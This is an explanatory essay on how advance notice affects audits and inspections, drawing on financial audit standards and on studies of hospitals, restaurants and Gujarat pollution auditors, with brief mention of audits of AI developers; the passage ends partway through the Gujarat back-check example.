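# Announced and Unannounced Audits, and the Gap Between Documented and Implemented Controls

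## What audits check and what notice changes

In an audit, someone who is not responsible for the work checks whether an organisation follows its own rules, its contracts or the law. Accountants audit company books. Inspectors do much the same in factories, hospitals, mines, drug plants and nuclear sites, and since 2026 a few outside researchers have examined the internal safeguards of companies that build advanced AI systems. Much of what they all examine consists of controls. A control is a rule, process or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. Examples include a second signature on large payments, a metal guard on a press, and a filter that stops a program from reaching the internet.

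A documented control is one described in an organisation's policies, procedures or reports. An implemented control is one that exists in the machinery and in what staff do. The two can differ without anyone lying. For example, a firm may replace a machine without updating the rule written for it, or the night shift may take the guard off a press because it slows the work. Whether an auditor notices the difference depends on what the auditor looks at, and sometimes on whether the firm knew about the audit in advance.

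### Design, presence and operation

A guard on a press can fail in three ways. Its design may let a hand reach the blade even when everyone follows the rule. The design may be good, but nobody ever fitted the guard. Or the guard may have been fitted, but it is off the press on half of the nights.

Financial auditors have the most developed vocabulary for distinguishing these. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's controls over financial reporting. To test design effectiveness, an auditor determines whether a control would prevent or detect the errors that matter if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor determines whether the control does run as designed and whether the person performing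 it has that competence and authority.

Auditors commonly use a walkthrough to check whether a control exists at all. As the PCAOB defines it, the auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's processes and information systems until it reaches the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the people there what the procedures require of them. For a payment, the auditor takes one invoice, sees who enters it, who checks it against the order and who signs it, and asks the signer what would make them refuse. A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design, and where the risk is low it may also be enough to judge its operation, although it covers only one transaction.

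The hardest thing to establish is that a control operated throughout a period. The PCAOB tells auditors that tests spread over a longer time give more evidence than tests over a shorter one, but the auditor's opinion on the controls refers to a single date, the end of the company's fiscal year. Management may replace a weak control before that date. If the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion. This is defensible because it gives companies a reason to fix weak controls, but it means that a clean opinion doesn't prove the controls worked all year. Security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 divide the same questions among separate reports or stages.

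### The procedures, from weakest to strongest

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance.

Inquiry means asking people. It takes little effort and is often the only way to learn why a process runs as it does, but the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control works. A plant manager who tells an auditor that the machine guards stay on may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

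Observation means watching others do the work. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, lists two limits. The evidence covers only the moment of watching, and people may work differently because they are being watched. An unannounced audit only partly solves the second problem, because an operator who sees the auditor arrive can still put a machine guard back in ten seconds.

Accountants use "inspection" to mean examining a record or a physical object, whereas safety regulators use it for the whole visit. A major advantage of inspecting records is that they cover past activity, so an auditor can read a year of payment approvals in an afternoon. Their reliability depends on their source. The PCAOB holds that evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when it is an original rather than a copy,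 and when auditors obtain it directly rather than second-hand. Auditors who rely on information the company produced must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls over it. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries, but they must investigate further if there are signs that a document may not be authentic.

In re-performance, the auditor carries out the control again and compares the result with the recorded one. For example, the auditor matches an invoice to the order and delivery note to see whether the approval was right, or lifts the guard on a press to see whether the press stops. This is strong evidence about what was re-performed, but it can still mislead. Even if the press stops when the auditor tests it at noon, someone may have wedged the switch open by midnight.

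A desktop review consists only of inspecting documents, usually away from the site. Auditors can reasonably judge the design of controls this way, but they get only weak evidence that the controls exist, unless the documents are records that staff could hardly have produced without doing the work.

Auditors rarely examine everything, so the choice of items matters too. Under the PCAOB standard, they may test all items, select specific ones (such as large or suspicious payments), or draw a sample to learn about the whole set. Findings from hand-picked items can't be generalised to the rest, and generalising is even riskier when the audited organisation picks the items.

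### Degrees of warning

An organisation typically knows the date of an announced audit weeks ahead. A short-notice audit gives hours or a few days of warning, and an unannounced audit gives none. US workplace-safety law is near the strict end of this range. *Advance notice of inspections*, a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), bars warning except in a short list of situations, and even then normally limits it to 24 hours. Anyone who tips off an employer without authority risks a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both. According to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, run by a trade publisher, OSHA restricts notice to prevent "speedy alteration or disguise".

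Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. US nursing homes are not told the date of their next inspection, but inspections tend to follow a schedule that the homes can guess. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a working paper, finds that homes reduce their effort in the low-risk period after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. In the paper's model, making the dates truly unpredictable would increase effort by about as much as inspecting 10% more often. That would be a modest but real gain at little cost, though the estimate comes from a simulated policy.

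In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) modelled a firm that earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Quality tends to rise when the firm makes a costly effort and to fall when it doesn't. Outsiders can't see that effort, and only an inspection reveals the current quality, so effort is worthwhile only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. If the firm knows the date, it has a strong incentive to make an effort just before the inspection and hardly any just after, which encourages what they call "window dressing". If an inspection is equally likely at every moment, the incentive never drops, and the regulator obtains full effort at the lowest cost.

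In the same model, periodic reviews at fixed dates work better when a regulator mainly wants information and firms have their own reasons to keep quality up, because a random visit may come too soon after the last one to reveal much. When the regulator also needs to give firms a reason to maintain quality, the best policy is to leave each firm alone for a period after an inspection, then inspect some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random times. Varas and colleagues leave out fines, arguing that reputation often matters more to firms. Their result also depends on quality changing over time. If neglect did permanent damage, a firm would gain nothing from tidying up before a fixed date.

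Continuous monitoring removes the gap between visits because the auditor, or an instrument the auditor controls, is always present. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point to US nuclear plants, each of which hosts at least two resident government inspectors, and to slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a federal inspector present. They favour a similar long-term presence at AI developers, but acknowledge that it takes more staff on both sides and that evaluators who stay for years may lose some of their independence.

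### Notice and evidence are separate choices

Whether to announce an audit and what to check during it are separate decisions, so an unannounced audit isn't necessarily a deeper one, though people often speak as if it were. An inspector can arrive without warning, read the safety manual in the manager's office and leave, having confirmed only that a control is documented. Another can set a date three months ahead and then spend a week re-running the company's own tests on equipment the inspector chooses, which comes much closer to confirming that the control is implemented.

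Notice can also be partial, since an organisation may know the date of an audit but not which site, records or tests the auditor will choose. For audits whose timing is known in advance, the PCAOB tells auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their testing from year to year so that it stays unpredictable.

Audits of hospitals, factories, mines, drug plants, nuclear sites and AI developers can be used to test whether advance notice matters only for evidence that the audited organisation can change before the auditor arrives. Organisations can change some kinds of evidence more than others.

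| What the auditor examines | What a week's warning allows |
|---|---|
| Written policies | Redrafting; the auditor still learns what the policy now is, though perhaps not how old it is |
| Records that the organisation keeps itself | Filling gaps, backdating, choosing which files to show |
| Staff at work, cleanliness, guards and alarms | Almost anything, and staff can undo it the day after |
| A live system that the auditor tests | Repair or reconfiguration for the day, most easily when staff know which test is coming |
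| Logs that staff cannot edit, records that outsiders hold | Very little, short of recruiting the outsider |
| Slow physical traces such as wear or contamination | Little, if repair takes longer than a week |

Advance notice helps a firm hide a lapsed control only if the firm can alter the evidence before the auditor arrives, doing so costs less than maintaining the control all year, and the alteration leaves no trace. Refitting a guard on a press meets all three conditions, but falsifying a year of bank statements meets none.

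Charnock and colleagues reach a similar view about AI developers. They write that unannounced reviews give more confidence that evaluators are seeing normal conditions, but may add little for targets that are hard to manipulate in advance. In their version of an unannounced review, the developer still agrees to a period within which a spot check may fall.

Notice can give an organization time to hide problems, but it can also give it time to make staff and records available. In an unannounced audit, the engineer who understands the system may be on holiday and the records may be in another city. The auditor may then miss evidence that an announced audit would have found, even though nobody has hidden anything. A fair comparison of the two kinds of audit has to count the evidence lost through concealment and through unavailability.

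### What random checks can catch

Sampling theory puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a control fails in a share p of cases and an auditor examines n cases picked at random. A single case looks fine with probability 1 − p, and all n look fine with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor therefore meets at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the second signature is missing on 5% of large payments, an auditor who checks 25 of them at random has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95^25) of finding at least one missing signature. The required sample grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs to check 59 payments if 5% lack the signature and 299 if 1% do.

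These figures hold only if the auditor draws the cases at random from a complete list and recognises every failure in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of the failures, a 5% failure rate is in effect 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one failure in 60 payments falls from 95% to 78%. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, although auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

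If the guard is off the press on 40% of ordinary days but the foreman always puts it back before a scheduled visit, then p is zero on the days the auditor sees, and the formula gives zero for any number of scheduled visits. One surprise visit catches the missing guard with probability 40%, and three with probability 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%. If the foreman instead forgets to put the guard back one time in ten, the failure rate on scheduled visit days is 4%, and three scheduled visits have about an 11.5% chance of catching it. More scheduled visits therefore help a little, but only when the concealment is sometimes careless.

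The visits must also be independent of one another, because three surprise visits in the week when the guard was away for repair provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose now that the press automatically records each time it runs without its guard, in a log that staff cannot alter. An auditor who announced the visit months ago and checks ten random days from last year's log has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one day when the press ran without its guard. That is well above the chance with three surprise visits, and it takes only one appointment. Where such a log exists, advance notice matters much less, and the auditor should focus on whether the log is complete and whether staff really cannot alter it.

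### Why so many audits come with a date

Some announced audits are favours to the audited, but there are good practical reasons for giving notice, and even regulators who forbid it make exceptions. OSHA allows notice when there is an apparent imminent danger that the employer should remove at once, when the inspection works best after business hours or needs special preparation, and when the right people, including employee representatives, must be present. It also allows notice whenever the local director judges that it would make an effective and thorough inspection more likely.

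In-depth audits tend to need preparation. A walkthrough is impossible if the people who run the process are away, and an auditor who wants to re-run a test needs the equipment free and someone to keep it safe. For AI developers, Charnock and colleagues say this preparation includes vetting the evaluators and arranging company-managed devices, supervision, interviews and access to systems. They add that a surprise visit might force a developer to pause or modify a large training run, the weeks-long computation that produces a model, and that companies may be less willing to accept unannounced reviews voluntarily. This reluctance matters most where no law requires the audit, because the company can refuse it.

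Announced inspections can also teach managers. Reske, Hedberg and colleagues (2007), in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, examined 1,314 restaurant inspections in Minneapolis from June 2001 to August 2003. They compared routine inspections before and after an announced one with routine inspections at restaurants that never had one. Citations for critical violations became significantly less frequent in two categories, one of which was whether the person in charge knew how to prevent foodborne disease. One would expect a planned conversation with an inspector to improve this knowledge, and managers keep what they learn after the inspector leaves, whereas a clean counter may not stay clean.

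In economic models, surprise inspections do not always produce more compliance than announced ones. *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2014) models an inspector whose diligence the regulator cannot see and a firm that may spend money on avoiding punishment instead of on complying. In *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2019), the firms also compete with one another, and which kind of inspection yields more compliance depends on the number of firms, demand and the cost of compliance. These results are theoretical and do not show how often the exceptions arise in practice.

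## Hospitals and restaurants: experiments that varied the notice

Health inspectors visit restaurants often and record every violation they cite. Many hospitals go through accreditation, in which an outside body sends surveyors every few years to compare the hospital with written standards. Researchers have compared announced and unannounced visits in both fields. Notice made no measurable difference in Danish hospitals, but inspectors in Las Vegas restaurants cited almost a third more critical violations when they came unannounced. Much of the difference between these results seems to depend on what the people inspected stood to gain by preparing and how fast they could do it.

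### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

The Danish Institute for Quality and Accreditation in Healthcare began accrediting every hospital in Denmark in 2010, with a full survey every third year on a date the hospital knew in advance. Doctors complained that preparing for the visits took time away from patients and produced too much paperwork. In 2014 the institute's board decided to find out whether it should switch to unannounced surveys. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the nationwide randomised trial that followed.

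The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones, but didn't tell any hospital which group it was in. They gave each hospital a date for a meeting at which the surveyors would report to management, and let it assume that the surveyors would come on the two days before. The surveyors came on those days at the 11 hospitals in the announced group, and about three months earlier at the other 12.

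All 23 hospitals therefore believed the same thing about the date, and the surprised ones had three months less to prepare. They still knew that a survey was coming, so the trial compares a visit on the expected date with an early one, which isn't quite the same as a completely unexpected visit.

The surveyors worked in pairs of one nurse and one doctor. They spent two days on "tracers", which follow patients' care through the hospital much as a walkthrough follows an invoice through a firm. In each department they visited, they rated whether staff were putting the accreditation standards into practice, using 113 indicators that covered organisation, continuity of care and patient safety. Ehlers and colleagues counted anything short of "consistent implementation" as non-compliance. The surveys produced 16,202 usable ratings, about 704 per hospital.

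The surveyors found consistent implementation in 96.0% of ratings at hospitals surveyed without notice and 96.5% at hospitals given notice. After allowing for differences between indicators, Ehlers and colleagues estimated the gap at −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) from −2.51 to 1.31. Chance could easily explain this gap. On six standards critical to patient safety, such as identifying patients correctly and giving medicines, the gap was −0.78 points and again not significant. On two more, including the treatment of cardiac arrest, every hospital in both groups scored 100%.

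The surveyors reported no shortage of time, records or staff at either kind of visit. Those on unannounced visits did not miss evidence for lack of the right people, as some fear they will, perhaps because a hospital always has staff on its wards and patients' records to hand. Ehlers and colleagues conclude that unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems in Danish hospitals.

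### How much the Danish result rules out

The trial's findings stayed confidential and could not affect any hospital's accreditation. Danish surveys normally have no formal financial or organisational consequences, but the institute publishes the details of each hospital's accreditation online, so hospitals usually have a reputation to protect, which was not at stake in the trial. A hospital with nothing to gain from a good score has little reason to spend weeks preparing, so surveyors see much the same ordinary day whether or not the visit is announced.

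Ehlers and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They write that managers who resented the burden of accreditation may have decided to do nothing, although political interest in survey results was high and the researchers could not confirm rumours of such a strategy. They add that it would probably have required an agreement among all the hospitals in a region. That argument is weak, since one busy hospital can skip its preparations without asking the others. Nobody measured how much the announced hospitals prepared, so the trial can't show whether preparation made no difference or simply didn't happen. Repeating the trial with published scores that count towards accreditation would help to separate these explanations.

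There is also a question about how precise the result is. Ratings from one hospital tend to resemble each other because the same managers and habits lie behind them, so 700 ratings from one hospital carry much less information than 700 from different hospitals. If ρ is the correlation between ratings within a hospital and m is the number of ratings per hospital, the ratings are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

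independent ones. Ehlers and colleagues planned for a correlation of 0.01, at which 700 ratings are worth about 88. The correlation they then calculated from the data was 0.11, at which 704 ratings are worth only about 9.

If the two correlations measure the same thing, the confidence interval should run from roughly −6 to +5 points, and the trial could not exclude the 5-point gap it was designed to detect. The published interval, which does exclude a 5-point gap, is about a third as wide and fits a correlation between 0.01 and 0.02. Ehlers and colleagues obtained it by redrawing hospitals at random from their sample 100 times, and 22 of the redraws produced no estimate. They don't explain how they calculated the 0.11, which may be on a different scale, so the published interval could still be right.

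Even then, ruling out a 5-point difference doesn't rule out much. The researchers designed the trial to detect a doubling of non-compliance, from an expected 5% of ratings at announced visits to 10% at unannounced ones. The announced hospitals failed on only 3.5% of ratings. A gap of 0.6 points on that base means 17% more failures at the hospitals visited unannounced, and the published interval extends to about 70% more. A moderate effect of surprise would therefore fit the data about as well as no effect.

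Ehlers and colleagues doubt that the result applies widely, because Denmark monitors its hospitals closely by other means and its accreditation threshold was relatively low. The surveyors also knew whether each visit was announced, but some expected a difference and others did not, and the researchers assigned them to teams at random.

### What happens around a visit

Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, reached a similar result in Dutch nursing homes. They found only three relevant articles in the literature. In their own exploratory study, inspectors visited homes unannounced and later returned by appointment. The inspectors found neither more risks nor different ones on the unannounced visits, but they got a better view of the care that staff delivered. Klerks and colleagues consider announced inspections the best way to assess how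 a home is organised and whether it has the preconditions for good care.

Because the surprise visit always came first, the homes had time to fix problems before the second visit, and the inspectors had time to learn where to look. Fixing problems would reduce the number of risks found at the announced visit, and the inspectors' experience would increase it, so the equal counts are hard to interpret. The other finding is more useful here. Inspectors can learn much of what they need to know about a home's organisation by examining plans, contracts and staff rosters at an announced visit, but the way a carer treats a resident is easier to judge at an unannounced one.

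Unlike those two studies, *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) followed an organisation as a survey approached. It tracked 27 measures at a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi over 48 months, using random monthly samples of patient records. Joint Commission International, the overseas affiliate of a large US accreditor, accredited the hospital in December 2009. In the year before the survey, 20 of the 27 measures improved significantly. Straight after it, seven measures dropped significantly and two rose. From then on, the trend worsened significantly in 13 measures and improved in one.

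The hospital seems to have worked hard for its survey and then relaxed, but its trends would have flattened to some extent anyway. The share of completed pain reassessments, for example, rose by about seven points a month before the survey, and a percentage can't rise that fast for long. The immediate drops are better evidence of slackening effort. The hospital also kept most of its gains. Three years later, performance was about 90%, some 20 points higher than in 2009. The study has no comparison hospital, so it can't show how much of this improvement was due to accreditation. Still, it suggests that the effort that makes an announced survey's results flattering can also produce lasting improvements.

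An unannounced survey that lasts several days is a surprise only at the start, because everyone then knows that the surveyors are there. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, switched to unannounced surveys in 2006. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used these surveys to study how hospitals perform while surveyors watch them. They examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and compared patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

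Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). Across the 244,787 survey-week admissions, that is about 290 fewer deaths, with a range of about 25 to 540. The adjusted difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. The mix of patients and the number of admissions were similar in both periods, so hospitals don't seem to have lowered mortality by turning sick people away. The drop was larger than 99.5% of those the researchers found when they shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times.

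The effect is small and its cause is unclear. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the safety problems they tracked separately, such as infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Jake Miller's Harvard Medical School article *Under Scrutiny* reports that the team thought clinicians under close observation may have been more vigilant. The result suggests that staff behave differently during a survey even when nobody warned them of it, which is awkward for auditors. According to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review, the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week as a survey week.

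### Australia switches to short notice

Australia has made short-notice visits compulsory on fairly thin evidence. Ehlers and colleagues found only one earlier empirical comparison, a pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes, which indicated that more organisations would fail at short notice than had failed in their previous survey. Another Australian trial followed in 2017. Short-notice assessment became mandatory for hospitals and day procedure services from July 2023, according to *Short notice accreditation assessment* (2023) by the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care. The Commission states on its page *Short notice assessments* that the aims are to support continuous implementation of its standards and to reduce the administrative burden of preparing for a visit.

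Hospitals can work out much of the window in which a short notice assessment will fall. Under the rules that Banks (2023) presented in *Commencing short notice assessments*, an assessment must happen at least once in each three-year cycle, begin at least four months before the current accreditation expires and come more than six months after the previous assessment. Western Health, a public hospital group in Melbourne, had accreditation that was due to lapse in May 2024, so the *NSQHS Accreditation Bulletin October* (2023) told its staff to expect the surveyors between July and December 2023, probably close to November. The bulletin also explained that 24 hours' notice would mean a call on a Thursday and a week-long survey starting on the Monday.

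So the hospital knows roughly which season to expect the surveyors, and then gets a working day and a weekend to prepare. That is probably enough to change the rosters and tidy the wards, but not to repair a training programme that lapsed a year ago. Earlier in the year, Western Health (2023) told staff that the change was positive because surveyors would see the hospitals as they really are.

*Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists tactics that hospitals may use during assessments: putting their most compliant staff on duty, distracting the assessors, building friendly relationships with them, and arranging the timetable so that they miss weak areas. Short notice makes the roster harder to arrange, but distraction and friendliness work just as well on an assessor who arrives unannounced.

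Scanlan and colleagues found little evidence on whether short notice works and none on its effect on a hospital's safety culture. Their own study covers two Queensland hospitals, with 331 and 36 beds, and compares 12 months of safety data before the first short-notice assessment with six months after it. They were still collecting data in April 2026. Because the study covers one health service and has no comparison group, it can describe how staff responded but will provide only weak evidence that shorter notice caused any change in patient safety.

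### Restaurants with an inspector next door

Restaurant inspections are usually unannounced, but some restaurants get a warning by accident. Casinos, hotels and shopping malls often contain several kitchens, and an inspector may visit several of them in one trip. The first kitchen gets no warning, but the others may hear that the inspector is in the building. The economist Matthew Makofske used these accidental warnings in two studies that compare each restaurant with itself across inspections.

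Makofske's first study, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (2018), covers 1,913 Los Angeles County establishments that were sometimes the only one inspected at their site that day and sometimes one of several. Over 9,545 inspections, inspectors cited 7.75% more violations when an establishment was the only one inspected, and 16.27% more major critical violations, the most serious class in the county's code. The data showed the date of each inspection but not the time, so the kitchens counted as warned include the first one inspected on each day with several inspections, which had no warning. The true effect of a warning is therefore probably larger than these figures.

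Las Vegas inspectors also record the time each inspection starts. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) analysed 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and early 2020. When a restaurant was inspected after another in the same building, its inspection began on average about 84 minutes after the inspector arrived. When the same restaurant was inspected first, it received 20.82% more demerits, the penalty points that determine its grade, and 30.96% more citations for critical violations, those directly related to preventing foodborne illness.

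The raw gap in demerits between surprised and warned kitchens was much wider, at 46%. It shrank to 21% once Makofske compared each restaurant only with itself and controlled for the inspector, the hour and the date. More than half of the apparent effect of surprise came from other differences, such as which restaurants tended to be inspected first.

Other explanations are still possible. Inspectors might start with the kitchen they already distrust, or pay less attention as the day goes on. Makofske controlled for each restaurant's previous score and looked separately at inspections by someone who had not done the restaurant's last routine inspection. To test for fatigue, he left out inspections that came later in a visit and started more than an hour into the inspector's shift. The effect stayed about the same size in the fatigue test and shrank only slightly when the inspector had changed.

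The best evidence that the warning itself mattered is that the gap depended on the type of violation. Restaurants inspected without notice got 25.56% more citations for lapses in procedure that a manager can correct with a quick reminder, such as staff not washing their hands when they should. For problems that nobody could fix the same day, such as broken refrigeration, bad plumbing and pests, the difference was only 4.91% and statistically close to zero. If tired or suspicious inspectors had caused the gap, there is no obvious reason why it would be so much smaller for these problems. This pattern is what one would expect if notice distorts only the evidence that people can change before the auditor reaches them.

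The difference in stakes helps reconcile these results with the Danish trial. Las Vegas restaurants must post their latest grade where customers can see it as they enter, 11 demerits are enough to lose an A, and repeated poor scores can close a restaurant. Restaurants therefore have reason to use even an hour's warning, whereas Danish hospitals had little to gain from three months' warning because their results would remain confidential. The effects were also fairly close in size. Surprise brought 21% more demerits in Las Vegas and an estimated 17% more failed ratings in Denmark, although the Danish figure could easily be zero and the two scales measure different things.

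The Las Vegas study also suggests a cheap remedy. On rare occasions, the health district sent several inspectors to a large site together to inspect different kitchens at the same time. This produces more surprise inspections per trip, and the inspectors can share a car.

### Visits that teach

Some health departments deliberately announce inspections. In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah tested this practice on 122 restaurants, according to the National Environmental Health Association conference abstract *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011). The department randomly assigned 63 restaurants to announced inspections and kept 59 on the usual unannounced ones. Inspectors visited each restaurant four times, and the department measured how often they cited the county's five most common critical violations.

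Two of the five violations, poor personal hygiene and dirty equipment, fell significantly in the announced group. In *The effects of innovative changes to restaurant inspection protocols*, Waters (2011) estimated that, after adjustment, the odds of a hygiene violation were about a ninth of what they would otherwise have been, and the odds of an equipment violation about a fifth. Effects this large from 63 restaurants are probably overestimates. Food temperatures, cross-contamination and sanitiser strength did not change significantly.

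Handwashing and clean equipment are also among the things Las Vegas kitchens could correct in 84 minutes. If the Salt Lake count includes the announced visits, part of the reduction may be restaurants cleaning up for the day. Random assignment rules out the health department having picked better restaurants to warn, but it doesn't show whether kitchens learned something or only prepared for an inspection they knew was coming.

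In Minneapolis, the announced visit began with a long interview with the person in charge about the kitchen's hazards and how that person controlled them. Inspectors then made unannounced routine visits to check whether the restaurant had dealt with the problems raised earlier. The table shows how often inspectors cited some common violations at each stage, according to *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*.

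| Violation | Surprise visit before | Announced visit | Surprise visit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge lacks knowledge of disease prevention | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| Food at risk of cross-contamination | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Equipment in poor repair | 36% | 14% | 17% |
| Dirty premises | 51% | 12% | 40% |

Inspectors cited dirty premises at half of the first surprise visits but at only 12% of the announced ones. A department that compared only these two figures would report a drop of 39 points. At the later surprise visits, the rate was 11 points lower than at the first ones. The announced visits may have caused little of even that lasting drop, because restaurants that never had an announced inspection also became cleaner over the period. The other 28 points could be due to restaurants cleaning for the day, or to inspectors being more interested in teaching than in writing citations,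 which is how the Minneapolis researchers explain the low counts.

Inspectors, however, found at least as many gaps in managers' knowledge of food safety at the announced visits as at the earlier surprise visits, since managers can't learn the subject overnight and the interview was designed to reveal what they didn't know. By the later surprise visits, citations for these gaps had fallen to 30%, while in restaurants without announced inspections they didn't fall significantly.

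An inspection therefore measures a restaurant's compliance and can also improve it afterward, and notice affects the two differently. The measurement is unreliable if the restaurant has cleaned up first, but improvement is more likely when the manager is there, has time to talk and isn't defensive. If 30% of kitchens break a rule on ordinary days but only 10% do so when they expect an inspector, announced visits miss two-thirds of the violators. If those visits also cut the ordinary rate from 30% to 20%, they have still done more good than surprise visits that measured 30% exactly and changed nothing. A regulator can't find out whether the ordinary rate has fallen by counting violations at announced visits, and has to make unannounced visits later.

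The Minneapolis evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Inspectors had some choice over which restaurants to visit first, and the restaurants that later received announced inspections had more violations of some kinds before the programme than the others did. Restaurants inspected on a bad day tend to do better next time, whatever the inspector does. Waters shows how misleading such selection can be. In Salt Lake Valley, restaurants that had received a follow-up inspection had 67% to 96% higher odds of the five violations afterwards than restaurants that had not, most likely because health departments send follow-up inspectors to kitchens that already have problems.

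In Minneapolis, complaints about suspected foodborne illness at restaurants in the programme rose from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months after the announced inspection. The researchers think that larger restaurants attract more complaints and were more likely to get an announced visit, and that better relations with inspectors may have led to more reporting. Size helps explain why these restaurants had more complaints than others, but it does less to explain why their rate rose. There were too few confirmed outbreaks to tell whether the visits reduced illness.

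Publicity can also improve behaviour without any teaching. Waters found that after the Salt Lake Valley department put inspection results online, the odds of four of the five violations fell significantly at routine inspections, and the fifth result was borderline. The adjusted reductions ranged from 20% to 36%.

Northern Nevada Public Health, which covers Reno, said in December 2025 that it would test announced annual inspections in 2026 for complex restaurants, hotels, pools and tattoo studios. According to its *NNPH to launch pilot program in 2026 featuring announced annual inspections* (2025), the notice will let operators have trained staff and records ready, and the inspections will focus on long-term controls rather than one-time corrections. The authority will still arrive unannounced for re-inspections, complaints and suspected hazards, and it promises to publish an evaluation.

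That evaluation needs a measure of conditions on ordinary days. The remaining surprise visits won't provide one, because inspectors make them where somebody already suspects a problem. If the authority judges the pilot by violations at the annual inspections, it will probably report an improvement even if the kitchens are no cleaner the rest of the year. A few unannounced visits to randomly chosen restaurants, some from the pilot and some from outside it, would show whether the teaching had worked.

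## Factory audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

A private auditor whom the audited organisation chooses and pays may gain from a false report, whereas the surveyors and inspectors who visited hospitals and restaurants had little to gain by misreporting what they saw. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, such private auditors routinely reported that factories met pollution limits when they did not. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

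### A market that rewarded leniency

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996, in response to complaints that the board's own inspections were failing, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A team from the firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the board early the next year.

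As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to requalify every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report, or cut off its water and electricity.

Audit prices suggest that these rules achieved little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300, and plants under the ordinary system said they paid 24,000 on average. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. A plant that only wants a passing number has no reason to pay for a real measurement, and an auditor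 known for leniency will attract more clients. The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished because the board wasn't acting on the reports, but lost.

### Taking the choice away from the plant

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

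Under the new system, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. The colleges did their own audits only at the most polluting class of plant, so they never competed for the plants in the experiment.

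In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the technicians' reading by the standard deviation of the technicians' readings. They then averaged the results into a single score, where zero meant that the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

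### Measuring one chimney twice

A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported. Suppose an auditor visits a dye works on an agreed date, samples the gas leaving the boiler and reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, just under the legal limit of 150. If that reading is randomly chosen for a back-check, technicians arrive without warning, typically about ten days later. They sample the gas at the same point with the same method and measure 260 milligrams.

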